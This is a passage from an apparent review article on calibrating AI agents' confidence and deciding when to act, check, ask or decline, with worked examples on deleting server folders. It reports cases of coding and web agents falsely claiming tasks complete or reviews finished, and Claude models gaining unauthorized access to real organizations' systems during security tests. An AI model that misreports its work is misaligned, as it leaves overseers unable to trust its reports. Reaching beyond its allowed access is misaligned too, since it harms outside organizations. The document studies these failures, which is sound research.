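Confidence fell partway through by about as much for attempts that succeeded as for those that failed, so the fall is weak evidence of growing realism. Seeing the finished code did not help the models tell successes from failures either. AUROC fell from 0.62 before starting to 0.58 afterwards for GPT, from 0.53 to 0.51 for Gemini, and from 0.64 to 0.55 for Claude. With only 100 tasks, these differences could be due to chance, though all three scores fell. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution distracts the reviewer from how hard the problem was.

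The instruction to find bugs lowered every model's confidence. In one case, an ordinary reviewer gave a one-line fix that later failed an 85% chance of working. The bug-finding reviewer noticed that a later function would still drop the new field, and gave the fix 25%. For Claude and Gemini, confidence fell more on failed solutions than on successful ones, so the instruction may have added information. For GPT, it fell equally on both, and Platt scaling of the ordinary estimates gave much better calibration, with an expected calibration error of 0.01 against 0.30.

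Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, gave agents 499 software tasks and asked them after every tool call to estimate their chance of solving the task. All ten models were overconfident. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, because their confidence rose even on tasks they went on to fail, though more slowly than on tasks they went on to solve. Only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. Models that reason at length before acting did no better than the others.

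These models are now at least a year old, but the household experiment used current ones, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. The simulator sometimes made an action fail or undid earlier work, for example by making the agent drop what it was holding. Late in a task, all eight models overestimated their progress by 11 to 22 percentage points. In one run, the agent dropped a piece of bread, inferred from its empty hand that it had eaten it, and reported progress with 88% confidence, though the bread was visible on the floor. Yang and colleagues found that such false reports also raised the models' confidence in the final result, so one early mistake can make every later estimate too high.

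An agent also makes a forecast when it tells the user that the work is done. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, the Tara Research Team (2026) asked coding agents to review every file in a set. The agents left some files unread in 67.9% of runs, and in 80.4% of those runs they falsely claimed a complete review or did not mention the unread files. Agents that made the false claim missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had read everything.

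Web agents can also wrongly report success when a site misleads them. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026), one agent submitted a product return, received a forged success response and declared the task finished without checking the order. Four of the six text-based agents ended nearly every altered task by declaring it complete, and 54% to 85% of those runs had failed. The researchers built these tasks to be difficult, so the rates are weak evidence about ordinary browsing.

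### Foresight, task difficulty and run length

To decide whether to stop an agent partway, its controller needs a number that falls when the current attempt starts to go wrong. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, to produce one. At every step the agent writes an action and its confidence *c* that the whole task will succeed. Once the attempt ends, every step in it gets the same label *Y*, 1 for success and 0 for failure, and earns a reward based on

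1 − (c − Y)²

Training uses a reward based on the Brier score and also rewards the agent for succeeding. Training on the final result avoids judging whether each action was correct, which is often unclear when a task has many solutions. The agent attempts each task six times.

In ALFWorld, a household game played in text, training reduced calibration error from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12 across four versions of the reward. Much of this improvement could come from simply lowering the agent's confidence, which fell from an average of 47.5% to between 8% and 16%. Failed attempts run longer than successful ones, so only 5.7% of all steps belonged to a success. An agent that always reported 5.7% confidence would have had almost no calibration error, even though its reports would not distinguish successful attempts from failed ones.

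AUROC can also mislead. Confidence may be higher on successful attempts because the task is easy, because the attempt is going well, or because the run is still short. A rule that uses only the step number, lowering its score by one each step, matched or beat all the trained agents over whole runs. Hathidara therefore also compared only the first three steps, where that rule does no better than chance, and separated the effect of an easy task from that of an attempt going well.

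| Comparison over the first three steps | What it can detect | AUROC before training | AUROC after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any successful step with any failed one | Easy tasks and good attempts | 0.69 | 0.74–0.79 |
| Average confidence on different tasks | Easy tasks | 0.83 | 0.85–0.90 |
| Attempts at the same task | Good attempts | 0.61 | 0.59–0.66 |

The gain in the first row was statistically significant for all four versions, the gain in the second row for one, and the gain in the third for none. Training also gave an earlier signal, with AUROC at the first step, before the game had given any feedback, rising from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70. The agent had learned to recognise the tasks it tends to fail, but not to tell when a particular attempt was failing. In a second text game, TextWorld, it did get better at comparing attempts at the same task, by 0.07 over the first three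 steps, but this gain disappeared over the full run.

A controller could still use confidence at early steps to pass unpromising tasks to a person at the start. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, the share from successful attempts rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%, compared with an overall success rate of 20%. The agent solved about as many tasks as before. Early confidence would be a poor way to detect later failures, such as a database migration that goes wrong halfway.

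### Will better models still be overconfident?

People who study AI risk disagree about how long the reliability of an agent's confidence will matter. Some worry that the first AI systems able to do most research or to design institutions could build something dangerous, without any bad intent, because they wrongly judged it safe. Training these systems to forecast world events might not help, since good forecasting may not carry over to judging their own work.

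The opposing argument is that a system capable enough to be that dangerous would notice its overconfidence after a few failures and correct it. Overconfidence also makes an agent less effective, so an overconfident system that tried something harmful might well fail partway. On this view, the worst mistakes come from particular false beliefs about the world, and lowering every confidence estimate by ten points would change few decisions.

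Those who remain worried reply that a system can be dangerous without being an ideal learner. They argue that very successful people are often poorly calibrated, and that correcting poor calibration might weaken some other ability that matters more to a system's success. They also point out that humans hold irrational beliefs and are still competent enough to cause disasters.

Barkan and colleagues offered models nine jobs in a row, each paying $1 for a correct program and costing $1 for a wrong one. Each model was capable of half the jobs and could see the results of those it had already taken. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half the offers, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 barely changed and made roughly nothing. After nine offers, every model still overestimated its success rate, predicting that it would be above 50%. The models' choices were approximately rational given their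 estimates, so the inaccurate estimates caused most of the losses.

Newer and more capable models are not consistently better calibrated. Barkan and colleagues found that overconfidence fell with capability among Claude models but not among GPT or Llama models. In *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the larger model in each generation was better calibrated on 200 multiple-choice questions. The best two, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, had Brier scores of 0.103, about level with the single human tester's 0.105. But the newer Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, far worse than the 0.1875 expected from guessing at random with 25% confidence. More reasoning generally helped GPT-5 in *ConfidenceBench*, but *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) cites earlier work in which longer reasoning made accuracy fall sharply while confidence stayed high.

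Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* that progress will not fix calibration unless developers aim for it. They say models are often well calibrated after their initial training on text, but later training to make them helpful damages this calibration. They also report that no major release since GPT-4 has included an explicit calibration evaluation, which makes the trend hard to follow. *The Illusion of Certainty* (2026) likewise found that more capable models stayed overconfident, but that changing the training method brought an 8-billion-parameter model's calibration close to that of the leading models.

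Average overconfidence therefore looks correctable when there is a record of past results. Two fitted constants remove most of it on familiar tasks, and a capable agent could presumably make the same correction itself. Overconfidence is more worrying for actions with no such record. An agent about to do something irreversible for the first time has no earlier failures of that kind to learn from.

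### Reporting competence in parts

A single percentage also gives a user no hint of what might be wrong. Robotics researchers had an answer to this before the recent work on language-model agents, called machine self-confidence. Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, set out a version in which an agent reports on five factors:

- outcome assessment: whether the results it expects are good enough
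- solver quality: how close its plan is likely to be to the best available
- model quality: how well its world model matches the world
- alignment quality: how well its objective matches what the user wants
- past experience: how it has done on similar tasks

A person sets the standard for each factor, and the agent reports how likely it is to meet that standard and by what margin. Suppose a user wants at least 50 gigabytes of disk space freed. The agent simulates its plan 1,000 times, frees at least 50 gigabytes in 900 runs, and reports high confidence in the outcome. If the user instead wants 80 gigabytes, and the same agent and plan reach that in only 300 runs, the agent reports much lower confidence.

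Israelsen and colleagues develop detailed methods for the first two factors, outcome assessment and solver quality, which an agent can compute using its own world model. Model quality is harder to assess because it requires a comparison with something outside the model. The pizza drone with the faulty map could simulate 1,000 deliveries, nearly all of them successful, and report high confidence in both its outcome and its plan.

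## When a belief is strong enough to act on

Suppose a designer has recalibrated the server agent so that folders it rates 97% likely to be unused are unused 97% of the time. The gains and losses of each action determine whether 97% is enough to justify it.

### Deriving the threshold

Let *p* be the agent's belief in the proposition that would make an action right, such as "this folder is unused". Acting gains G if the proposition is true and loses L if it is false, and not acting is worth 0. The expected value of acting is

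p · G − (1 − p) · L

This is positive when p · (G + L) is greater than L, so the agent should act when

p > L / (L + G)

The action threshold is the possible loss divided by the sum of the possible gain and loss. In the disk-space example, deleting the folder gains 2 if the belief is right and loses 200 if it is wrong, so the threshold is 200/202, or about 0.990. Moving the folder to the bin gains 2 or loses 4, so the threshold is 4/6, or about 0.667. A belief of 0.97 is therefore strong enough to justify moving the folder to the bin but not deleting it.

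In terms of odds, the agent should act when p / (1 − p) exceeds L / G. A belief of 0.97 means odds of about 32 to 1, which is enough for the bin (2 to 1) but not for deletion (100 to 1). If the lost work were worth ten times as much, deletion would require odds of 1,000 to 1, or a belief of 0.999. An agent that just meets this threshold is wrong about a tenth as often as one that just meets the original threshold of 0.990, although the two differ by only 0.009.

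G and L are measured relative to what happens if the agent does nothing. When the disk is about to fill up, doing nothing is worth −50, so deleting an unused folder gains 52 and deleting one in use loses only 150. The threshold falls to 150/202, or about 0.743.

The threshold only shows whether an action is better than doing nothing. If the agent's belief that the folder is unused is 0.995, deleting it is worth +0.99, which is better than doing nothing, but moving it to the bin is worth +1.97. Deletion could be the better choice only if it had some advantage over the bin. Suppose moving the folder takes a while, which cuts the bin's gain from 2 to 1.9. Deletion is then better by 0.1 if the folder is unused and worse by 196 if it is in use, so the agent should prefer deletion only if its belief is above 196/196.1, or about 0.9995.

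High thresholds leave little room for poor calibration. An agent that assigns a probability of 0.995 when the true frequency is 0.98 would choose deletion over doing nothing, even though deletion then has an expected value of −2.04. It also takes a lot of data to show that an agent meets a high threshold. By the rule of three, the agent would have to judge about 300 folders without a mistake before anyone could be 95% confident that its error rate is below 1%.

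### Chow's rule for uncertain classifications

Engineers building pattern recognisers faced the same choice much earlier. A program that reads handwritten digits can guess at an unclear digit or reject it and leave it to a person. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rule for rejecting. As Hellman and Raviv (1970) state it in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, the program finds the most probable class and rejects the input if that class's probability is below a threshold *t*. How bad an error is compared with a rejection determines *t*.

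If an error carries a penalty of 1, a rejection a penalty of *c* and a correct answer no penalty, the program should answer when its probability of being right exceeds 1 − *c*. The action threshold, L / (L + G), gives the same result. Compared with rejecting, a right answer reduces the penalty by *c*, so G = *c*, and a wrong one increases it by 1 − *c*, so L = 1 − *c*. The threshold is therefore (1 − *c*) / (1 − *c* + *c*), or 1 − *c*.

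With c = 0.2, the program answers when its probability is above 0.8. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the difference between 0.88 and 0.96 then doesn't matter, because the decision is the same. An agent can likewise save effort by estimating its belief only precisely enough to tell which side of the threshold it is on, and for the bin a rough estimate is usually enough.

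Raising the threshold reduces errors but increases rejections. Hellman and Raviv give a limit on the increase. At a threshold of t, every rejected input had at least a 1 − t chance of being misclassified, so the share of rejected inputs can't exceed P / (1 − t), where P is the error rate with no rejections. If a program would be wrong 1% of the time without rejections, it rejects at most 10% of inputs at a threshold of 0.9. At 0.99 the formula gives 100%, so it sets no limit. To guarantee at most 10% at that threshold, the program would need an error rate of 0.1% before any rejections.

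These results assume that the probabilities are right. According to *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018), Chow's rule is optimal only when the probabilities are known exactly, which is impossible in practice. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) reports that when the estimates contain errors, a separate threshold for each class can do better than a single one. An agent that is overconfident about log folders but accurate about caches could similarly use a higher threshold for log folders, or recalibrate its probabilities for each separately.

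*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version of the rule in which the rejection cost varies by input, much as an agent's losses vary by action.

### Why one cutoff for every action fails

Telling the agent to act on anything it believes with at least 95% confidence avoids estimating gains and losses for each action, but the threshold is right only for actions where L is 19 times G, which makes L / (L + G) equal 0.95. Under this rule, the agent would not bin a folder at a belief of 0.90, although doing so is worth +1.4, and would delete one at 0.97, although doing so is worth −4.06.

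A lottery shows that no other cutoff would solve the problem. Suppose a lottery has 1,000 tickets and one prize of $1,000,000, and an agent holds one ticket. Its belief that the ticket will lose is 0.999. It has two ways to act on that belief:

- It can accept a bet that pays $1 if the ticket loses and costs $10 if it wins. The threshold is 10/11, or about 0.909, and the bet is worth about +$0.99.
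- It can throw the ticket away, which saves $1 of storage if the ticket loses and forfeits the prize if it wins. The threshold is about 0.999999, and throwing it away is worth about −$999.

A cutoff of 0.999 or less allows both actions, and a higher cutoff forbids both. The agent should take the bet and keep the ticket.

Fixed cutoffs cause a further problem if the agent treats every belief that passes as a fact. *A Normative Comparison of Threshold Views Through Computer Simulations* (Huang, 2022) describes this as the lottery paradox. The agent concludes that each of 1,000 lottery tickets will lose, although it knows that one of them will win.

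Suppose a server's disk holds 1,000 folders, exactly one of which is in use, and the agent can't tell which. Deleting an unused folder gains 2, and deleting the one in use loses 200. The agent believes with probability 0.999 that any given folder is unused, so deleting that folder has an expected value of about +1.80. Deleting all of them gains 1,998 and loses 200, for a total of +1,798. This is certain to destroy someone's work, but the total already includes that loss. The agent would make a mistake if it recorded each folder as unused, combined the records into "nothing on this disk is in use", and cancelled the disk's backups, because the combined statement is certainly false.

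People still have reasons to want simple cutoffs. Huang notes that plain beliefs take less memory than probabilities and let a person stop deliberating. Huang also simulated agents that made decisions under time pressure with several kinds of threshold, some of which rose with the stakes. Some agents considered every possibility, while others considered only a few. Which kind did best depended on the difficulty and the stakes, and no simple rule did well everywhere. A rule flexible enough to do well was too complicated to save much thinking. A program can divide L by L + G almost as easily as it can look up a constant, but estimating L is hard.

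### Treating a belief as certain

Recording a belief as a fact can be harmful even when the belief is well supported. *How to act on what you know* (Heil, 2024) discusses a case by the philosopher Baron Reed in which a researcher asks a volunteer when Julius Caesar was born. The right answer earns a jelly bean, a wrong one brings an extremely painful electric shock, and silence brings neither.

Heil assigns a correct answer the value 1, a wrong answer −1,000 and silence 0, so answering is worthwhile only if the probability of being right is above 1,000/1,001, or about 0.999. A volunteer who is 99% sure would expect −9.01 from answering and should stay silent. But a volunteer who counts "100 BC" as known, and gives everything known a probability of 1, would calculate an expected value of +1 and answer.

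Some philosophers respond that high stakes require more secure knowledge, and others that the volunteer no longer knows the date once so much depends on it. Heil prefers to say that the stakes affect how a person relies on what they know. All of them want the possibility of error to count when an error would be terrible. A program does not account for that possibility if its plans check only whether `unused(fax)` is in its list of beliefs.

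An agent can also get such a fact from its instructions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. The testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet.

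Suppose breaking into a simulated system is worth 1, because it completes the exercise, and breaking into a real one loses 10,000. Breaking in is then worthwhile only if the probability that the system is simulated exceeds about 0.9999. The testers' statement that it is simulated is good evidence, but it may not justify that much confidence, since configuration mistakes could easily affect more than one test in 10,000. We can't tell from their statement how strongly Claude believed it. An agent that took it as certain would have given no weight to the possibility of harming a real organization.

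### What a success rate implies about beliefs

Designers may set a target for an agent's success rate instead of a threshold for each action. For example, they may require that at least 95% of the folders it deletes be unused. Zamir and Moses (2020), in *Probably Approximately Knowing*, worked out what such a target implies about the agent's beliefs when it acts.

In their example, two agents, Alice and Bob, try to fire at the same moment. Whenever Alice fires, the probability that Bob is firing too must be at least 0.95. On getting the signal to go, Alice sends Bob two messages, each with a 0.1 chance of getting lost. If at least one arrives, Bob replies "Yes" and fires in the next round. If neither arrives, he replies "No" and never fires. His reply also has a 0.1 chance of getting lost. Alice fires in the round after Bob's reply, whether she receives "Yes", "No" or nothing.

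| What Alice receives | Probability | Her belief that Bob is firing |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.891 | 1 |
| Nothing | 0.100 | 0.99 |
| "No" | 0.009 | 0 |

There is a 1% chance that both of Alice's messages get lost, so Alice and Bob succeed 99% of the time and easily meet the target. But in 0.9% of cases, Alice fires even though she is certain that Bob is not firing.

Her average belief when she fires is 0.891 × 1 + 0.100 × 0.99 + 0.009 × 0 = 0.99, the same as the success rate. Zamir and Moses prove that this holds generally. For an action *a* and a condition φ that should be true when the agent takes it,

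P(φ is true when the agent does a) = E[the agent's belief in φ when it does a]

Both sides of the equation cover only the runs in which the agent does *a*. We can group those runs by what the agent knew when it acted. Within each group, the agent's belief in φ is the fraction of runs in which φ is true, so averaging that belief over the groups gives the overall fraction, and the two sides are equal.

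The theorem requires that, given the agent's information, whether the agent acts is independent of whether φ is true. This always holds if the information fully determines the action, or if φ is only about the past or present, as in "this folder is unused".

It can fail when the agent chooses at random. Suppose an agent tosses a fair coin to decide whether to do *a*, and φ is "the agent will not do *a*". Its belief in φ is 0.5 before the toss, but φ is false whenever the agent does *a*. Language-model agents often choose their actions with some randomness, so this could matter for their beliefs about the future. If an agent estimates the probability that no program will fail tonight before it has chosen an action, the estimate averages over all the actions it might take. The agent avoids the problem by predicting the result of each action separately, as the formula for expected loss requires.

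The theorem also assumes that an agent's belief is the correct probability given its information, so an overconfident agent will not satisfy it. Designers can test for this by comparing the agent's average belief when it acts with its success rate. If the poorly calibrated server agent from the previous section had deleted only the folders it rated 95%, its average belief would have been 0.95 and its success rate 0.80.

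An agent can meet a target for how often a condition is true when it acts, even if its belief in that condition is nearly always below the target. Suppose the target is 95%, and an agent that always acts meets it because the condition is true in 95% of runs. In 1% of runs, the agent gets a message that proves the condition true. In the other 99%, it gets a different message, which lowers its belief to 0.94/0.99, or about 0.9495, just below the target.

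An agent that meets a high target success rate can't often act on a belief far below that target, though. Zamir and Moses show that if the success rate is at least 1 − ε², then the agent's belief is at least 1 − ε in at least a fraction 1 − ε of the cases where it acts. Across these cases, the agent's doubt, defined as one minus its belief, averages at most ε². If the doubt were greater than ε in more than a fraction ε of them, those cases alone would push the average above ε².

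For a success rate of 99%, ε is 0.1, so Alice's belief must be at least 0.9 in at least 90% of the cases where she fires. If a company requires 99.99% of deleted folders to be unused, at least 99% of the deletions must rest on a belief of at least 0.99 that the folder is unused. Zamir and Moses say such an agent "probably approximately" knows the condition is true.

A target success rate is still a weaker safeguard than a threshold on each action. An agent that deletes 1,000 folders could meet a 99% target even if it was certain that ten of them were in use. A threshold on each action would have stopped those ten deletions. Alice would also do better to hold back after a "No", because the pair would then succeed in about 99.9% (0.99/0.991) of the cases where she fires.

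### Is one probability enough?

The threshold uses a single probability, regardless of how much evidence supports it. Bayesian decision theory accepts this and holds that higher stakes only need to change L, and therefore the threshold. Hill, in *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making*, argues that higher stakes also call for probabilities that the decision maker holds with more confidence, meaning that they are surer of the probability itself.

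Hill's argument starts from cases in which the probability is the same but the evidence differs. Half the balls in a million draws from one urn were black, and nobody has drawn from a second urn. On the Bayesian view, someone who gives black a probability of 1/2 for both urns must be equally willing to bet on either, yet many people prefer the urn they know about. A doctor may also judge that two patients each have a 2/3 chance of a disease that calls for invasive treatment, even though the first patient's tests all agree and the second's contradict each other. Hill thinks it would be reasonable to be more cautious with the second patient.

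Hill replaces the single probability with nested sets of probabilities. The smallest set contains the best estimates, and each larger set adds more alternatives, so a statement that holds for every probability in a larger set deserves more confidence. The decision maker uses a larger set when the stakes are higher. Under one possible rule, the decision maker then values each action at its lowest expected value over the chosen set.

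Suppose the server agent estimates a 0.995 probability that each of two folders is unused, basing one estimate on years of access records and the other on the folder's name. The agent uses only its best estimate when deciding whether to move a folder to the bin, but it considers a wider range of probabilities when deciding whether to delete one.

| Evidence | Range used for deletion | Value of bin | Lowest value of deletion |
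|---|---|---|---|
| Access records | 0.993 to 0.997 | +1.97 | +0.59 |
| Name only | 0.900 to 0.999 | +1.97 | −18.20 |

Moving the folder to the bin is the best option in both cases. If the server had no bin, Hill's agent would delete only the folder with access records, while a Bayesian agent would value each deletion at +0.99 and delete both folders.

A Bayesian can object that this caution is wasteful. If 99.5% of 1,000 folders judged unused by name really are unused, deleting them all gains 1,990 and loses 1,000, so an agent that refuses gives up a net 990. A defender of Hill's view can answer that an agent with little evidence can't assume the 99.5% is right. A track record for a particular type of folder would largely settle the disagreement for that type, because the agent could use the observed frequency and Hill's range would narrow around it.

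Another Bayesian answer is that an agent with weak evidence should look for more, but if it can't get more, the weakness shouldn't change its choice. On this view, the doctor should order another test for the second patient. Hill accepts that Bayesians can represent weak evidence by how far new information would move a probability, but replies that this concerns learning and has no effect on the choice itself. The disagreement therefore matters most when the agent has to decide before it can learn more.

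The Bayesian case also includes an argument about betting. If a person has a single price at which they would either buy or sell each bet, and those prices break the laws of probability, someone can sell them a set of bets, called a Dutch book, that loses money whatever happens. Hill replies that nobody needs to have a single price. If an urn holds 100 balls, at least 10 of them black and at least 20 white, a person might pay up to $0.1 million for a bet that wins $1 million on black, but sell it only for $0.8 million or more. Hill shows that prices set by the nested sets can't lead to a Dutch book either, even though they change with the stakes.

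Hill's reply is less convincing for sequences of choices. Giving up the Bayesian rule means giving up one of its axioms, and critics argue that this leads to bad decisions when one choice follows another. Hill cites attempts to rebut these arguments, but mainly argues that the Bayesian rule's problems with poor evidence are worse. That may not be true for a software agent that makes hundreds of connected decisions in a single task.

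Bayesians also value the division between facts and values, which lets experts supply the probabilities and policy makers supply the losses. Hill's account keeps a version of this division, in which experts supply the nested sets and policy makers decide how large a set each level of stakes requires. Two companies could therefore use the same agent with the same beliefs and still set different levels of caution for deleting customer data.

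In practice, the sets need numbers, which can come from the range of probabilities that fits an agent's record, such as 0.09 to 0.91 after two coin flips. Ranges calculated at 50%, 95% and 99.9% confidence are nested, as Hill's account requires. Someone must still choose which range goes with which action. A very wide range would block almost every risky action, but it wouldn't always favour inaction. On the disk that is about to fill up, deleting the folder when the agent knows only its name has a lowest value of −18.2, which is still better than doing nothing.

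### Do agents act on what they believe?

A threshold is useful only if the agent's actions follow from its beliefs. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model. The model had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal in a 9-by-9 grid. At each step it saw the whole grid as text, reasoned about it and chose one of four directions. The data cover 3,194 decisions in 200 attempts.

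The researchers estimated the model's beliefs with probes, which are small classifiers that read facts such as the agent's position from the model's internal activity. They estimated its values by finding the values for each state that best explained its moves. The belief-action gap is the difference between the best available action and the chosen one, both judged by those beliefs and values:

gap = (highest expected value of any action) − (expected value of the chosen action)

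In the disk-space example, moving the folder to the bin is worth +1.82 and deleting it is worth −4.06, so an agent that deleted it would have a gap of 5.88. An agent that chose the bin would have a gap of 0, even if the folder turned out to be in use.

The average gap was 0.467 when the model had to move before reasoning and 0.268 when it moved afterwards. The gap also shrank, from 0.514 to 0.288, in the 2,465 decisions where the probes had read every fact correctly. Clearer knowledge of the grid doesn't seem to explain the improvement. On positions the probes had not seen in training, they identified the model's exact location 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% afterwards.

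Okcu and colleagues also questioned the model directly. In three cases they describe, it correctly reported that a wall blocked a direction but moved that way anyway. In another test, they interrupted its reasoning to ask for its preferred move and for facts about the grid. The preferred move changed 682 times, but the correctness of the reported facts changed in only 14 of those cases. The model switched from a best move to a worse one 161 times, and in 66 of these all six reported facts were right before and after the switch.

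Inserting a single unsupported sentence saying that the model's second-choice move was correct could also change its choice. When the model's probability for the move it would eventually make was below 0.7, its preference switched every time. When that probability was at least 0.95, it still switched 62.5% of the time.

The gap figures are rough. Before reasoning, the estimated values predicted only 29.2% of the model's moves in new states, barely better than the 25% from guessing among four directions. After reasoning, they predicted 45.2%. Some of the measured gap may therefore come from errors in the estimated values. The researchers also fitted those values separately before and after reasoning, so 0.467 and 0.268 may not be on quite the same scale. Probes can show that a fact is readable from the model's activity, but not that the model uses it.

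The study covers one small model in one simple grid, and larger models may behave differently. In Barkan and colleagues' experiment with paid jobs, for instance, the models' choices roughly matched their own estimates.

A model may propose an action even when its reported belief is below the threshold for acting. Designers can guard against this by having the harness calculate the threshold, L / (L + G), from losses they have set, and block the call if the reported belief is lower. If the threshold for deleting a folder is between 0.97 and 0.995, the harness will block a model that reports 0.97, but it will still allow the deletion if the model wrongly reports 0.995.

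## When to check, ask or decline before acting

An agent whose confidence is below the threshold for acting can look for more evidence, ask a person or decline to act. Each option has a downside, even if only a delay, so the agent has to estimate whether the extra caution is worth it.

### The value of a check

Suppose the server has no bin, so the agent can only delete the folder or leave it alone. At a belief of 0.97, deleting it is worth −4.06 and leaving it is worth 0. A check that costs 0.5 would show for certain whether anything uses the folder. There is a 0.97 chance that nothing does, in which case the agent deletes the folder and gains 2. Otherwise it leaves the folder alone. Checking first is therefore worth

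0.97 × 2 + 0.03 × 0 − 0.5 = +1.44

which is better than either choice without the check. Ronald Howard, one of the founders of decision analysis, described this way of pricing evidence in 1966. The value of information is what the agent expects to get if it decides after seeing the result, minus what it expects if it decides now:

VOI = Σ_z P(z) · maxₐ EV(a | z) − maxₐ EV(a)

Here *z* runs over the possible results of the check, and EV(a | z) is the expected value of action *a* once the agent has seen result *z*. The first term is the expected value if the agent chooses its action after seeing the result, and the second is the expected value if it chooses beforehand. For the folder, the two terms are 1.94 and 0, so the check is worthwhile if the value lost by making it is less than 1.94.

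The answer changes if the server does have a bin. Moving the folder there is worth +1.82 without a check, and certainty would raise that only to 1.94. The same check is now worth 0.12, so it would be a waste if it took 0.5 of effort. An agent often doesn't need to investigate when it can take a low-effort action that someone can reverse.

The mathematician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that a free check can't have negative value. According to *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025), the proof assumes that the check leaves the agent's options and values unchanged, and that the agent is certain it will update by Bayes' rule and then pick the action with the highest expected value. Agents that follow other rules may refuse free evidence. For example, an agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may refuse it because it could be misleading. Neth notes that agents that use ranges of probabilities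 may also refuse free evidence, which is a further drawback of Hill's approach.

### Checks that cannot change the decision

Suppose the agent's only way to check is to search an access log that reveals half of the folders in use. If the search finds nothing, the agent's belief that the folder is unused rises from 0.97 to about 0.985. That is still below the 0.990 needed for deletion, so the agent would leave the folder alone whatever the search found. The search therefore has no value for this decision, even though finding nothing would roughly halve the estimated chance that the folder is in use.

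If a search that reveals 90% of the folders in use finds nothing, the belief rises to about 0.997 and deletion becomes worthwhile. The value of that search is 0.97 × 2 − 0.003 × 200, or 1.34. A search must reveal at least 68% of the folders in use to have any value for this decision. The bin has a threshold of only 0.667, so evidence would have to lower the belief below that to change the decision. If the evidence could lower it only to 0.8, the agent would use the bin anyway.

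*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out an easy mistake in scoring checks, which is to rate each one by how much it reduces the expected loss of the planned action. Averaged over the check's possible results, that reduction is always zero. A perfect check would find the folder unused 97% of the time and in use 3% of the time, but if the agent deleted it regardless, the average value of deleting it would still be −4.06. An agent using this score would never run a check, because none would score high enough to justify running it.

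### How rising stakes change the choice

Agents that work over many sessions store facts and act on them later, when the facts may be out of date. Wang and colleagues give the example of a shipping address stored sixty days ago with a recorded confidence of 0.72. The address may be reliable enough for sending printed documents but not for a valuable parcel. The memory's age, source and confidence are the same in both cases, so the agent cannot use a score computed from the memory alone to decide which shipment needs a check.

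They prove that as the loss from an error rises, the best choice can move from acting to checking and then to declining without a check. Suppose the address is wrong with probability 0.1. Declining to send the parcel costs 1. A check costs 0.1 and is right 90% of the time, whether the address is correct or not. If θ is the loss from sending the parcel to a wrong address, the expected losses are:

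- Act now: 0.1 · θ
- Decline now: 1
- Check, then act only if the check confirms the address: 0.1 + 0.01 · θ + 0.18

The 0.01 is the chance that the address is wrong and the check confirms it anyway (0.1 × 0.1). The 0.18 is the chance that the check disputes the address, rightly or wrongly (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1), in which case the agent declines and incurs a loss of 1. The agent should act without checking when θ is below 0.28/0.09, or about 3.1, check when θ is between 3.1 and 72, and decline when θ is above 72.

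| Loss if the address is wrong | Act now | Check first | Decline now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 2.00 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 10.00 | 1.10 | 1.00 |

In the last row, the agent would decline even if the check confirmed the address, so it would lose 0.1 by checking without changing its decision. A confirmed address still has a 1.2% chance of being wrong, which is too high to justify acting when the loss exceeds 82. When the loss is between 72 and 82, a confirmation would justify acting, but the expected benefit is smaller than the 0.1 lost by checking.

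The upper limit depends heavily on the check's reliability. Increasing reliability from 90% to 99% raises the limit from 72 to 792. A perfect check removes the limit, as long as the check costs less than 0.9.

Several weak checks can be worth running together even when one alone is not. When the possible loss is 100, a single 90% check is worthless, but an agent with two such checks could run the second if the first confirms the address, and act only if both do. That plan has an expected loss of about 0.55, compared with 1 for declining. This assumes the two checks make independent errors, which two searches of the same database would not. An agent that values checks one at a time will miss the plan, much as Russell and Wefald's one-step rule stops simulating too early.

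### Testing the rule on stored memories

Wang and colleagues built these calculations into AMV-Guard, a program that examines an agent's proposed action before it runs. The guard lists the stored facts that the action depends on, and a statistical model estimates the chance that each one is wrong from features such as its age, its source and any conflicting records. The guard then runs the check with the highest value, updates its estimates and repeats. When no single check is worth running, it looks for a pair of checks that would be worth running together. The guard lets the action run, declines it, or tells the agent to plan again if a fact the action needs is almost certainly false.

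The main test used ToolSandbox, a simulated set of tools for tasks such as sending messages and changing phone settings. The researchers let an agent store facts, secretly changed some of them, and recorded what it then tried to do. Some of the checks were unreliable or out of service. A second test, in a simulation of everyday apps called AppWorld, used only the guard's central calculation. It combined all the facts behind an action into one, with a single check.

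| Test and method | Safe actions allowed | Cases with a harmful action | Average cost of checks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolSandbox, always act | 100% | 66.7% | 0 | 68.2% |
| ToolSandbox, run every check | 100% | 23.7% | 1.98 | 74.6% |
| ToolSandbox, AMV-Guard | 100% | 0% | 1.22 | 73.9% |
| AppWorld, always act | 100% | 19.0% | 0 | 35.5% |
| AppWorld, run every check | 54.7% | 6.3% | 5.60 | 11.0% |
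| AppWorld, AMV-Guard | 70.5% | 7.9% | 2.09 | 28.0% |

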